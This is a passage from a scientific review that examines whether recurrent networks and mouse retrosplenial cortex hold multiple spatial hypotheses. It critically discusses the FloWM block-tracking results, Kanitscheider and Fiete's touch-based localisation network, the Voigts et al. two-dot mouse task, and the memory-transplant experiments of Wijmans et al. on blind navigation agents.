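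Objects that leave the camera's view are harder to locate. In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a room where coloured blocks slide and bounce off the walls. Their model, FloWM, stores learned features in a top-down grid centred on the agent. It shifts the grid as the agent moves, and keeps several copies that drift at different built-in velocities, so a block's features can follow the block while it is out of sight. A decoder located the blocks with 96 percent accuracy from FloWM's memory, but with less than 1 percent accuracy for two video diffusion models.

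McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested how much of this success is due to the decoder. They gave FloWM 70 images of the room, then 70 further actions without images, and decoded each block's exact cell with two decoders. The larger one reads the whole grid and has about 7 million weights per block colour. The smaller one has 1,282 and scores each cell from that cell's features alone, so it can find a block only if the memory stores it in the right place.

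They also built a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and updates them with a Kalman filter. The simulator gave it slightly noisy block positions, so it did not have to interpret images. In the table, "in view" means the block lies where the camera would be pointing, although no method receives an image at that stage.

| Method | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
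|---|---|---|
| FloWM, large decoder | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| FloWM, single-cell decoder | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Tracker | 90.9% | 90.8% |

The large decoder therefore relies on neighbouring cells or on a nonlinear combination of features for about a quarter of the out-of-view blocks it finds. The grid contains the information, but the decoder has to compute part of the answer from it.

FloWM's advantage for blocks in view is surprising because the model has no new evidence about them. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the advantage to the model writing its own predicted images back into the grid. The large decoder's accuracy rose from 89.6 to 94.2 percent when a block entered the camera's field of view during this stage. The predicted image comes from the memory, so it cannot add information about where the block is, but it probably makes existing information easier to decode. A researcher could mistake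 this rise for a belief being updated by an observation.

The built-in velocities also limit what the grid can track. When blocks moved diagonally, the large decoder found 3.5 percent of the out-of-view blocks, while the tracker still found 93.1 percent. A Bayes filter with the wrong rules of motion would also assign probability to the wrong places.

Blocks that the camera saw only once come closest to a test of several hypotheses. In the standard setting, each block moves in one of four directions, and a tracker needs at least two sightings to measure a velocity. After a long gap, the tracker found 0.6 percent of the blocks seen once, while FloWM with the large decoder found 30.2 percent. Without a measured velocity, the tracker left its estimate where the block had been or, in most cases, moved it after mistaking other blocks for that one.

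When the decoded answer was one of the four cells that these directions lead to, it was the correct one 89 percent of the time, whereas four equally weighted candidates would give at most about 25 percent. FloWM had evidently picked up some cue to the direction, though McMillen and Yilmaz could not identify the cue. Because they scored only one answer per block, their results do not show whether the grid also kept the other directions with smaller weights. One could test this by scoring the decoder's full probabilities with log loss and comparing the result with the score of a filter that tracks all four directions. The agent's own position would still be certain, since its movements in this room are exact.

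## Indistinguishable landmarks in recurrent networks and mice

The agent in the room of sliding blocks always knew its own position. The simulated rat in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (Kanitscheider and Fiete, 2016) has to work out its position by touch, because it can feel the walls of its arena but not see them. Kanitscheider and Fiete trained a recurrent network to output the rat's coordinates from its sensations, using the rat's true position as the right answer. The maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues instead learned from reward, and had to track their position only as far as it helped them reach the goal.

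### Finding a position by touch

Each arena is a random polygon with ten corners. The network receives noisy estimates of the rat's speed and turning. When the rat touches a wall, the network also receives a noisy reading of the rat's distance and angle to the wall. The walls have no other features, so the same reading can come from many places along the boundary.

The network has 256 LSTM units and two output units, one for each coordinate, and it learns by minimising squared error. Kanitscheider and Fiete trained it on three versions of the task:

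| Task | Unknown at the start | Training trials | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar arena | The starting point | 5,000 | Same as a particle filter that has the arena's shape |
| 100 familiar arenas | Which arena it is | 250,000 | Same as such a filter, once the network has identified the arena |
| New arenas | The arena's shape | 300,000 | About 50 percent above such a filter |

Only the first task begins with uncertainty about position. In the second, the rat always starts from the same point, and in the third, the network outputs its position relative to the start, so the main unknown in both is the layout.

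In the familiar arena, the particle filter's belief was often stretched along an arc or had several peaks. The network's error fell sharply over about the first five wall contacts and matched the filter's throughout. Two simpler methods did much worse. One only added up the rat's movements, so it never recovered from the unknown starting position and its error kept growing. The other kept a single position estimate and corrected it at each wall contact. It roughly located the rat at first, but its estimate then drifted away from the true position.

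The second comparison is useful because the maze studies had no baseline for an agent that stores one guess. If the network had stored only one guess, its error should have looked more like that of the single-estimate method. However, a network could also store an estimate and its uncertainty, as a Kalman filter does, which is more than one guess but less than a full belief. Kanitscheider and Fiete did not include this baseline, so the error curves alone do not show that the network kept separate candidate locations.

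### What squared error trains a memory to keep

This network, like the decoders that output a single position, can output only the average of two candidates, but its memory may still have to hold both. Suppose a rat is in a corridor 10 metres long. In one case it is certainly at the 5-metre mark, and in another it is equally likely to be at 2 or 8 metres. The best output is 5 metres in both cases. The rat then walks 2 metres to the right without touching the end wall. In the first case it is at 7 metres. In the second it must be at 4, because a rat that started from 8 would have reached the wall. A network whose memory was the same in both cases would make large errors at this later step, so training pushes it to store the two cases differently.

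Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, tested this idea on tasks from perception research. They trained a small network to combine two noisy cues into one estimate, with only the true value as feedback. They then froze its hidden layer and connected it to a new network that also received a third cue. To weight the third cue properly, the new network needs information about how reliable the first two were. Suppose the first two cues together give an estimate of 10, and the third gives 16 with a variance of 2. The best estimate is 12 if the variance of the first two combined is 1, but 14 if it is 4. The new network came close to the best possible performance, so the frozen layer had largely kept the uncertainty, although its training had not directly required it.

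Kanitscheider and Fiete found that a linear decoder could predict the covariance of the particle filter's belief from the hidden units of the familiar-arena network. The covariance describes uncertainty with three numbers, which give how widely the belief spreads and in which direction. Like the particle summaries of Gupta and colleagues, it can be nearly the same for one broad peak and for two separate ones. Part of the prediction could also come from a count of wall contacts, because uncertainty tends to fall as contacts accumulate.

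In the 100-arena task, the network also outputs a probability for each arena, so multiple hypotheses are visible. Early in a trial it gives some probability to many arenas, and further wall contacts narrow the set until one is left. These hypotheses are about which arena the rat is in, not its position within the arena. After 200 seconds, the network identified the right arena almost every time.

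For this task Kanitscheider and Fiete also ran particle filters that had to identify the arena themselves, and judged the network comparable to a filter with 10,000 particles. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, read the same graph as showing 4,000. Even the largest filter sometimes settled too early on the wrong arena, after losing the particles that represented the right one. The network took longer to choose and was more accurate. The filter therefore did not closely approximate the correct belief in this task, so matching it is a weaker result than in the single arena.

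Many hidden units were active only when the rat was in certain parts of the arena. These units resemble place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that respond to particular locations. Few units were sensitive to the rat's heading, and most were active in different locations from one arena to the next. One NIPS reviewer objected that the areas where units were active did not have the roughly round shape found in rodents.

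The memory also held information about arenas that were not used in training the network. Kanitscheider and Fiete froze the network from the third task and trained only a new linear output to identify which of 100 arenas the rat was in. Late in a trial, the output was correct almost 85 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. They interpret this as a simple form of map-building. A reviewer asked why a map was necessary, since a few features that identify each arena would be enough. The reviewers also doubted that the network would work in arenas unlike those in training, because the new arenas came from the same random distribution as the old ones.

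A network can acquire a belief-like memory without being trained on its true position. In *Predictive Learning Induces Probabilistic Cognitive Maps*, an agent learned to predict future images from noisy vision and self-motion, and its hidden activity closely resembled the correct belief about position and heading. The resemblance was much weaker when the agent learned to reproduce its current image instead. Supervision with the true position makes the task easier to analyse because it specifies exactly what the network had to compute. However, the results then show what a recurrent memory can learn rather than what an agent would learn on its own.

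### Two identical dots

In *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025) gave mice a similar problem. A mouse moves freely in a dark circular arena, 50 centimetres across, with 16 identical ports evenly spaced around the wall. A screen under the floor can show two identical white dots, a and b, each next to a port. The port at dot b gives water, and every other port, including the one at dot a, gives a timeout. Dot b lies a fixed distance counterclockwise from dot a, and nothing else distinguishes them. A camera tracks the mouse, and the computer shows a dot only when the mouse is within about 10 centimetres of it, so the mouse never sees both at once.

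By the end of training, the dots were four or five ports apart. Four ports are 90 degrees, so a mouse that follows the wall counterclockwise gets from a to b after 90 degrees, but from b to a only after 270. The mouse can therefore identify the second dot from how far it has come since the first, and in which direction:

| Travel since the first dot | First dot | Second dot |
|---|---|---|
| 90° counterclockwise | a | b |
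| 270° counterclockwise | b | a |
| 90° clockwise | b | a |
| 270° clockwise | a | b |

The second dot looks the same in all four rows, so a mouse that had forgotten the first dot, or its path since then, would have to guess. The mouse therefore has to keep some information in memory from one sighting to the next.

The Bayes filter's belief is spread around the whole arena at the start. It has two peaks of equal weight after the first dot and one peak after the second. It can also narrow to one peak before the second dot, because if the mouse has gone more than 90 degrees counterclockwise without seeing another dot, the first one must have been b.

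To keep the mouse from using smells or its sense of direction from the previous trial, Voigts and colleagues made it chase six to eight blinking dots around the arena between trials, while the computer rotated the landmarks and the rewarded port together to a new random angle. Training took 30 to 40 days, and recordings began only when a mouse made more correct port visits than incorrect ones. A mouse that went to either landmark at random would make about as many of each, so meeting this criterion indicates that the mouse could tell the landmarks apart.

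### The companion network

To find out how a recurrent network could solve this kind of problem, Voigts and colleagues trained one on a simplified version, in which the animal runs around a circular track. The network has 128 recurrent units and receives a noisy velocity signal. At each landmark, it also receives a map that shows where all the landmarks are but not which one the animal has reached.

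Unlike the touch-based network, it does not output coordinates. It has a row of 70 output units, each with its own preferred position on the track, and the training target is a bump of activity centred on the true position. This small change makes a second hypothesis visible. With squared error, the best activity for a unit with preferred position $z$ is the average of the possible targets, weighted by the correct belief:

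$$o(z)=\sum_s b(s)\,g(z-s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the animal is at $s$, and $g$ is the shape of the bump, with a height of one. If the belief is split evenly between two distant positions, the best output is two bumps of about half height. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the bumps have about those heights.

The trained network's output had two bumps after the first landmark and one after the second. Two-bump states did not appear in a version that received the identity of each landmark, so they reflected the ambiguity of the task. The network located the animal about as accurately as a particle filter, and more accurately than a method that kept one estimate and reset it to the nearest landmark. A decoder could also estimate the variance of the particle filter's posterior from the network's activity.

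The mechanism is easiest to see in the hidden layer, where three dimensions capture most of the activity. Before the second landmark appears, the activity moves through this space as the animal moves. If the landmark appears after the short counterclockwise distance, the input pushes the activity from its current region to the point that encodes b. If no landmark appears there, the activity moves on into another region, and the same input later pushes it to the point that encodes a. The network needs no separate signal to distinguish the two cases.

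Voigts and colleagues measured when one of the two bumps disappeared and how often the remaining one was correct. A stricter test of the weights would compare the bump heights with the particle filter's probabilities at each step when the evidence is weak. The test series that widens the gap between the landmarks from 120 to 180 degrees would suit this comparison. When the gap is 170 degrees, the distance in the other direction is 190 degrees, so a noisy sense of distance should leave the network with unequal weights on both positions. At 180 degrees, the second landmark cannot resolve the ambiguity.

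### Recordings from the mice

Voigts and colleagues recorded from the retrosplenial cortex, a region that combines signals about self-motion, position, vision and reward. Fischer, Mojica Soto-Albors and colleagues (2020) had found in *Representation of visual landmarks in retrosplenial cortex* that visual landmarks anchor the neurons' spatial activity there. The main data come from four mice and 16 sessions. Each session yielded 49 to 86 simultaneously recorded neurons. The total across sessions is 984, though this may count some neurons more than once.

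The first decoder predicted the phase of the trial, meaning whether the mouse had seen no dots, one dot or two. It was linear, or in some analyses a small network without memory. Voigts and colleagues tested it on trials left out of its training, and it performed above chance. Most neurons carried information about both the phase and the mouse's location, so there was no separate group of neurons for hypotheses. Each neuron's spatial firing pattern also changed more when the second dot appeared than it did within a phase.

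The number of dots seen is a crude stand-in for a hypothesis because it indicates how many positions an ideal observer would still consider, but not which ones. It also rises with time, so a neuron whose activity drifted over the trial could help the decoder. To check whether the neurons merely encoded the dot count, Voigts and colleagues decoded the number of blinking dots in the chasing task. The same neurons had a different code in that task. Across 92 sessions from the training period, the phase was also easier to decode when the mouse performed better.

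A more informative test is whether activity before the second dot becomes visible differs depending on what that dot will turn out to be. The mouse's movements could confound this test, because neurons in this region respond to them. Voigts and colleagues therefore selected trials by hand in which the mouse approached the second dot along a similar path, as seen from its own point of view, and aligned them to the moment the dot became visible. In the resulting 133 trials from six sessions, what the mouse saw and did just before that moment was about the same.

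The activity was still closer together between trials that led to the same dot than between trials that led to different dots, both when the dot became visible and 200 milliseconds later. Voigts and colleagues measured these distances after passing the recordings through a small LSTM trained to decode position. Because an LSTM has its own memory, the difference could in principle come from earlier activity that the LSTM had stored and the neurons had lost. This is unlikely, because Voigts and colleagues also decoded the difference directly from the firing rates.

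### Two weighted positions or one unresolved state

According to MIT's press summary of the study, *How the brain distinguishes between ambiguous hypotheses* (2025), nobody had seen activity patterns for simultaneous hypotheses in the brain before. The recordings show that the retrosplenial cortex holds information needed to identify the second dot, but it is less clear that this information represents two positions at once.

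After the first dot, the mouse needs to remember only its displacement from that dot. If it is now 60 degrees counterclockwise of the dot, it is equally likely to be 60 degrees past a or 60 degrees past b. Anyone who knew the layout could therefore work out the correct belief from a memory of "one dot seen, 60 degrees back", and could work out the displacement from the two candidate positions. So even the two-way comparison by Kuo and colleagues, which detected plain records of past observations in the lamp example, would not distinguish a memory of displacement from a belief about position here.

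The matched trials do not settle this question either. The approach to the second dot was similar in both groups, but the path from the first dot had to differ, because it determines which dot comes second. A neuron that tracked the distance or direction travelled since the first dot would therefore fire differently in the two groups, even if it represented no hypothesis about the mouse's position in the arena. Voigts and colleagues found that the neurons' activity related more to the last dot during the one-dot phase and more to the arena as a whole after the second dot. This fits a stored displacement at least as well as two stored positions.

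A mouse could also solve the task with a single guess. Suppose it wrongly takes the first dot for a and runs counterclockwise. It expects to find b after 90 degrees, but nothing appears. Since there are only two possibilities, the first dot must have been b. So the mouse can correct its guess without having kept the alternative in mind, as long as it remembers how far it has run.

A neuron's firing at a given spot varied more before the second dot than after it, as one would expect if mice guessed differently from trial to trial. But the companion network showed a similar, stronger effect. Its units had two distinct firing levels at the same position, even though its output held both hypotheses. The mouse neurons did not show two levels, though noise or smoothing of the firing rates might have hidden them. The variability is therefore consistent with mice either guessing differently across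 trials or holding both hypotheses at once.

Activity could also alternate quickly between the two hypotheses. *Associative Memory Storage and Retrieval* describes this in the hippocampus after researchers abruptly switched the visual cues of one familiar box to those of another. For a while, activity flickered between the maps of the two boxes and rarely mixed them. Each change of map was usually complete within one cycle of the theta rhythm, roughly an eighth of a second. Mark, Romani and colleagues (2017), in *Theta‐paced flickering between place‐cell maps in the hippocampus*, reproduced the effect in a model whose connections change strength over short periods. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, activity for the current environment and for an alternative one occurred at opposite phases of the theta rhythm.

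The mouse analyses would probably miss such alternation. The decoder for the number of dots used firing rates smoothed over about three seconds, and even the unsmoothed spike counts that Voigts and colleagues used to follow activity over time covered 750 milliseconds, or about six theta cycles. Averaging over such a window makes rapid switching between two patterns look like a stable mixture of them. The hippocampal results also qualify the claim of a first, because they had already shown two competing maps in neural activity, though mostly one after the other and not in a task where the animal had to reason from one landmark to the next.

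The task also cannot show graded weights. The two dots are perfectly reliable, so apart from errors in the mouse's sense of distance, the correct belief is either evenly split or settled. One could add an unreliable cue like the lamp, such as a tone at the first dot that is right 80 percent of the time, and check whether the neurons' activity fell between its patterns for an even split and for certainty. One could also train a position decoder and look for a second, smaller peak where the mouse would be if the first dot had been the other one. Voigts and colleagues tracked this alternative position in the companion network's output. For the mice, they scored a position decoder by the probability it gave to the true position.

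That decoder was also an LSTM with its own memory, so even two well-weighted peaks in its output would not have shown that the neurons encoded both hypotheses at that moment.

### Evidence that the mice use the hypothesis

Voigts and colleagues argue on several grounds that the mouse uses the stored information in its decision, which the information's presence alone would not show. The differences before the second dot continued after it appeared, as they did in the companion network, where the earlier state determines how the network interprets the landmark. Pairs of neurons that tended to fire together during the one-dot phase also usually did so after the second dot. The median correlation between the two phases' patterns was 0.74, compared with 0.73 in the companion network. This stability matters because an early state can reliably influence a later one only if the circuit follows consistent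 rules.

A decoder could predict better than chance whether a mouse's next port visit would be correct, using neural activity from the five seconds before the second dot became visible. This is the most direct link between the neural activity and behaviour. Voigts and colleagues used 11 sessions for this analysis and balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect visits. The prediction failed in sessions from early in training, when the mice performed poorly.

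In some of the matched trials, activity before one dot also lay close to the activity that usually preceded the other. That activity then tended to move in the same direction as its neighbours from the other group, as expected if a badly placed state leads the mouse to misidentify the dot.

However, a decoder could predict success without detecting the mouse's hypothesis about its location. A tired or distracted mouse may run differently, have unusual neural activity and make more mistakes, and Voigts and colleagues do not describe matching the paths for this analysis. On trials with the same path since the first dot, predicting which dot the mouse will take the second one to be would link the stored state more closely to the decision, because a lapse of attention would make errors more common but would not explain their direction.

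Voigts and colleagues also silenced the region in another four mice by injecting muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. These mice had learned a simpler task that required combining a remembered position in the arena with visual landmarks. They did worse on this task with the region silenced. They could still find a port by direct visual search, which needs no memory, so the drug had not just impaired their sight or movement.

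The experiment shows that the region is necessary for combining memory with landmarks, but not that the mice relied on the hypothesis states found in the two-dot task. Muscimol affects everything the region does, and these mice did not perform the two-dot task in the experiment.

Particle.news' summary, *Mouse Brain Circuits Hold Multiple Spatial Hypotheses to Guide Navigation*, reports that "optogenetic or pharmacological disruption" impaired the mice's ability to resolve the ambiguity between landmarks. The paper's inactivation experiment did not use optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. The same summary attributes the hypotheses to distinct groups of neurons, but most recorded neurons carried information about both phase and location. MIT's summary does not mention disruption. It describes the patterns as collapsing into the one for the correct hypothesis, which leaves out the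 trials where the mouse chose wrongly.

A direct test would move the neurons' activity from one hypothesis state to the other just before the second dot appears. If the mouse then treated dot a as dot b, the stored state would have determined how it interpreted the landmark. Ehrlich and colleagues did the equivalent in transformers by swapping one encoded belief for another. In a mouse, the test would require controlling many neurons individually, because the same cells also carry information about where the animal is.

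## Blind agents and the maps decoded from their memory

The mice in the two-dot task knew their arena but not where they were in it. By contrast, a sensor gives the blind agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues their exact position and heading relative to their starting point at every step, but they cannot see the house they are in and are not given its layout. Because their uncertainty is about layout rather than position, a good map decoded from their memory is not evidence that a memory can hold several possible positions. One experiment, in which the researchers switched off the position sensor, comes closer to testing that.

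Wijmans and colleagues use "map" to mean any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They point out that John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's stricter definition of a cognitive map also requires an animal to reach its goal from any starting place without outside information about where that place is. The blind agents normally have that information.

### Finding a goal without sight

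The agent enters a scanned copy of a real house and receives the coordinates of a goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its memory is the hidden and cell states of a three-layer LSTM, 3,072 numbers in total. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning and tested it on 1,008 episodes in 18 buildings it had never entered, with goals up to 30 metres away.

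The agent reached the goal in 95.1 percent of episodes. Its path efficiency, a standard measure called SPL, was 62.9 percent:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,l_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $l_i$ is the length of the agent's path. A successful episode with a 16-metre path scores 62.5 percent if the shortest path is 10 metres.

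The "Bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows the wall whenever it hits one, is less efficient than the blind agent. Even when Wijmans and colleagues told it at every wall whether left or right was better, its efficiency was only 46.0 percent, although it always reached the goal. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, had a success rate of 94.0 percent and an efficiency of 83.0 percent.

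The blind agent spends most of an episode near a wall, although its reward favours direct routes. In an unknown house, it can learn where things are only by touching them. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same network in one house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect shortest paths and did not follow walls, but it failed every time in a new house. Its weights had stored the layout, as the weights of agents trained in the fixed mazes of Mirowski and colleagues could also do.

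The agent has no collision sensor either. It can infer a collision when a forward move changes its position by less than it should. A linear decoder applied to the memory was 98 percent accurate at detecting whether the last move had hit something, and 96 percent accurate with only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. Detecting a collision requires little memory, because the agent only has to compare its new position with the previous one.

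To test how far back the agent's memory is useful, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at every step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k=1$, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving as $k$ increased to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent walks 89 metres on average. The agent therefore acts on information from hundreds of steps earlier, which decoding alone could not have shown.

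The exact length is less certain because cutting off the history puts the network in situations that did not occur in training, which could itself harm performance. Agents trained from the beginning with a limited history did better for a given $k$. But even agents trained with 256 steps, the longest limit that Wijmans and colleagues could feasibly train, did not match those with unlimited memory.

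### The memory transplant

The main experiment tests whether a second agent can benefit from the first one's memory:

1. The first agent walks from a start to a goal in a new house, and the researchers save its final memory.
2. They place a second agent of the same design at the start and load the saved memory into it instead of the usual zeros. It uses the same coordinates as the first agent and begins with the heading that the first agent had at the end.
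3. The second agent walks to the same goal. In another version, it begins at the goal and walks back to the start.

The second agent has its own weights, learned by doing this task in the training houses, and its training does not change the first agent. Neither agent has been in the test houses before, so any information the second agent has about a particular house at the start must come from the transplant, apart from any hint in its starting heading.

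The second agent, which started with the first agent's memory, reached an efficiency of 85.0 percent, 22 points above the first agent's 62.9. Only part of this gain comes from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, and others that started with the memory of a random-weight network fed the first agent's trajectory. Both controls reached an efficiency of about 72 percent. The trained memory therefore added about 13 points to efficiency and about 4 points to the success rate.

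An agent with an empty memory did 9 points better than the first agent, partly because the second task exists only if the first agent found the goal. Wijmans and colleagues therefore dropped the 50 episodes in which the first agent failed, each of which had counted as zero in that agent's average. Without them, the first agent's efficiency would be about 66 percent.

The starting heading may explain some of the other 6 points. If the first agent was facing north when it reached the goal, the way into the goal's room is probably from the south. Wijmans and colleagues say that this heading does not tell the second agent which way to set off, but it could still help near the end. They do not measure its effect. The controls receive the same heading and face the same selection of episodes, so the 13-point difference is the one to use.

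The memory of an untrained network was no better than an empty one. Running a trajectory through a recurrent network is not enough to produce a memory that helps a second agent, even when that agent is trained to use it.

To see where the gain came from, Wijmans and colleagues hand-marked detours, which they call "excursions", in 216 episodes. A detour is a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. They found at least one in 62 percent of the episodes, and the average detour was 8.2 metres long. They then measured how far points on the first agent's path were from the second agent's path, and subtracted the same measure taken from the second path to the first. The difference is large when the first path contains loops that the second one skips. It was 0.52 with the trained memory, 0.21 with the empty one and 0.23 with the untrained one.

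The second agent also walked through places the first had never visited. Wijmans and colleagues give the example of the second agent crossing a room diagonally after the first had followed two of its sides. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path. On the way back from the goal, the distance was 0.55 metres.

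These distances are small for a house, and some may only reflect the second agent walking down the middle of a corridor where the first had followed the wall. An agent with no memory would also stray from the first path, so straying is evidence of a shortcut only because the second agent also became more efficient.

The transplant worked about equally well in both directions, so the memory probably does not hold a list of movements to replay in order. A list of places along the route, with the loops removed, is harder to rule out, because an agent could follow it in either direction and cut some corners using general knowledge of houses, without a map of the areas beside the route.

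### What the decoder adds to the map

Wijmans and colleagues next trained a decoder to predict an occupancy map from the agent's final memory, labelling each cell of a 96 by 96 grid as free or blocked. The decoder makes predictions only within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, since a blind agent has little information about rooms it never approached. Unlike the decoders in Memory Maze, it does not need the agent's position as an input, because the agent's sensor uses the same coordinates as the map.

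The score is intersection over union, the area that the decoded and true maps share divided by the area that either covers. In 5,000 episodes in new houses, it averaged 32.5 percent with the trained memory and 12.5 percent with the untrained one. If the decoded and true areas were equally large, about half of the decoded area would be correct at 32.5 percent, and less than a quarter at 12.5 percent.

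Both decoders could learn what houses usually look like, so that knowledge alone does not explain the gap. Training the agent must have either increased the information in its memory about the route and the walls or made that information easier to decode.

The gap does not show how much of the map the memory contains. In one example, the agent walks close to one wall of a corridor and the decoder draws a second, parallel wall that the agent never touched. The memory may supply only the agent's positions and its collisions with the first wall, since the decoder has learned from the training houses that a long wall often has another one opposite. Wijmans and colleagues accept that predictions about unvisited places need this general knowledge as well as the agent's memory.

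Inferring the second wall is reasonable, because a correct belief about the layout would also draw on what houses are usually like. But the decoded map would look the same whether the agent made the inference while walking or the decoder made it afterwards. A useful control would be to give a decoder the list of positions and collisions directly. If its maps were equally good, a readable record of the walk in the agent's memory would be enough to explain the original result.

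The transplant has the same ambiguity, because the second agent also learned about houses in general during training. When it cuts across an unvisited part of a room, the positions of two walls may come from the transplanted memory, while the expectation that the floor between them is clear may come from the second agent's own weights.

The decoded map is also a poor measure of uncertainty about the layout. Wijmans and colleagues trained the decoder with focal loss instead of ordinary log loss:

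$$L=-\alpha\,(1-p)^2\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct label. The factor $(1-p)^2$ reduces the weight of cells that the decoder already labels well. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.75 for blocked cells and 0.25 for free ones, so errors on blocked cells count three times as much.

For a cell that is free with probability 0.8, the best output is 0.8 with log loss but about 0.53 with this focal loss, so even an ideal decoder's outputs are not calibrated. The best output favours "blocked" once the true probability of an obstacle exceeds 25 percent. If the example map shows the label with the higher output in each cell, the second corridor wall could mean only that a wall there was fairly likely.

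This was meant to help the decoder find thin walls, and it may do so. To measure the uncertainty stored in the memory, one would train another decoder on the same memory with log loss and compare that decoder's probabilities with those of an observer who knows the agent's full history and has the same general knowledge of houses.

### Forgotten detours

The agent's memory keeps some parts of its walk better than others. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from a different episode. The decoders made larger errors for positions on detours than elsewhere on the route. In the example shown, another decoder, which drew all visited places on a map, gave lower confidence to a detour than to the rest of the path.

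Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and remembers what matters for reaching the goal. If so, it resembles the networks of Lambrechts and colleagues, which lost information about variables irrelevant to reward. Forgetting would also explain part of the transplant result more simply, since the second agent wouldn't need to compare routes on a map to skip a detour that is missing from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues themselves attribute some of the shortcuts to forgetting.

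An agent can forget the shape of a dead-end room but still remember that it is a dead end. If it forgets both, it might walk into the room again. The decoders for past positions cannot distinguish these cases because they predict only where the agent went, not what it learned there.

The error measure also makes errors on detours look worse than they are, because it divides the error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. If the agent has just come out of a side room, an error of half a metre for a position one metre inside the room counts as 50 percent. If the agent had walked straight on for 8 metres instead, the same error would count as about 6 percent. Scoring in metres would remove this effect. Wijmans and colleagues scored the last tenth of each detour separately, which probably excludes some of the closest positions but not all of them.

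These decoders output a single point, so they cannot show whether the memory holds several hypotheses about a past position.

Predictions of the agent's future positions have the same limit. The decoders beat the control for positions 10 steps ahead but not for positions much further ahead, and their errors were large when the agent later turned back. Wijmans and colleagues explain that an agent with information that a route was blocked would not have taken it. But an agent could take a route to which it assigned a 70 percent chance of being open. Its memory should encode some probability of turning back, and only a decoder that outputs a distribution could reveal it.

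### Navigation from memory alone

In the transplant experiments, the second agent received its position at every step. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a version without this input. This version's only information about the house and its own movement came from the transplanted memory and its previous action. They added a reward for turning in the right direction, because the agent otherwise had trouble learning to turn around.

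The agent often completed trips of up to 5 metres. Walking back from the goal was easier than repeating the outward trip. It started the return trip facing the same way as the first agent had on arrival, so some of its success came from turning round and going forward, which required no map.

This is the one setting in the study where the agent's position is uncertain. Its moves are exact, so it could track its position by counting them if it never hit anything. But it used to detect collisions from its position readings, which it no longer has. Suppose it takes eight steps towards a doorway. It may have gone through and be 2 metres further on, or hit the door frame after 1 metre and stayed there. The correct belief then has two peaks, and no later observation will remove either.

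The agent could still become more certain by moving. If it walked into a corner that it would reach from both places, it would end up in the same spot whichever hypothesis was true. An agent that stored only its most likely position would have no reason to do this.

Wijmans and colleagues measured only how efficiently this agent reached its target. A decoder with one output per cell could show whether the agent's memory keeps both positions after a possible collision. The simulator specifies the walls and the rules of movement, so researchers could compute the correct belief given the true layout, or average it over layouts that fit the first agent's history.

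### Why sighted agents gave a mixed result

If blind agents learn maps, one might expect agents with a camera to learn better ones. Wijmans and colleagues tested an agent with a depth camera and the same position sensor. A transplant would have shown little, because this agent already took nearly the shortest path and left a second agent almost nothing to improve. They could still decode maps from its memory:

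| Memory | Overlap with the true map | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained sighted agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network, same trajectories | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on blocked cells. A decoder that gives every cell the same label scores 50 percent. The trained memory does better on this measure but worse on overlap, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment gives no convincing evidence either way.

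The two measures can disagree because a decoder that labels almost everything the same may still score well on overlap. In an example where 42 of 100 cells are blocked and overlap is scored on the blocked areas, a decoder that marks 40 of the blocked cells and 52 of the free ones as blocked has an overlap of 42.6 percent and a balanced accuracy of 52.8 percent. A decoder that marks 26 of the blocked cells and 22 of the free ones as blocked has a lower overlap, 40.6 percent, but a higher balanced accuracy, 62.0 percent.

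These made-up decoders come close to the published scores, although the first has learned almost nothing about where the walls are. The focal loss weighting would encourage this kind of decoder, since it penalizes missed obstacles heavily. The paper does not give the share of blocked cells, so we cannot tell whether this happened. If it did, the trained sighted memory does hold some of the layout. The results for blind agents also need this check, because Wijmans and colleagues report only overlap for them.

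Their own explanation is that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with depth images can steer around obstacles as they appear, while a blind agent has to remember each wall it has touched. They add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser representation, such as a graph of connected places, and get the details from its camera. A decoder that predicts every cell of a grid would have trouble recovering the layout from such a graph.

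*Fundamental Vision-Based Navigation Algorithms* (2024) makes the first suggestion more plausible. It trained simple sighted agents on a basic navigation task and sorted their behaviour into distinct strategies, which its title calls indirect sequential, biased diffusion and direct pathing. Sighted agents can evidently solve a navigation task in several ways, some of which don't need a detailed map.

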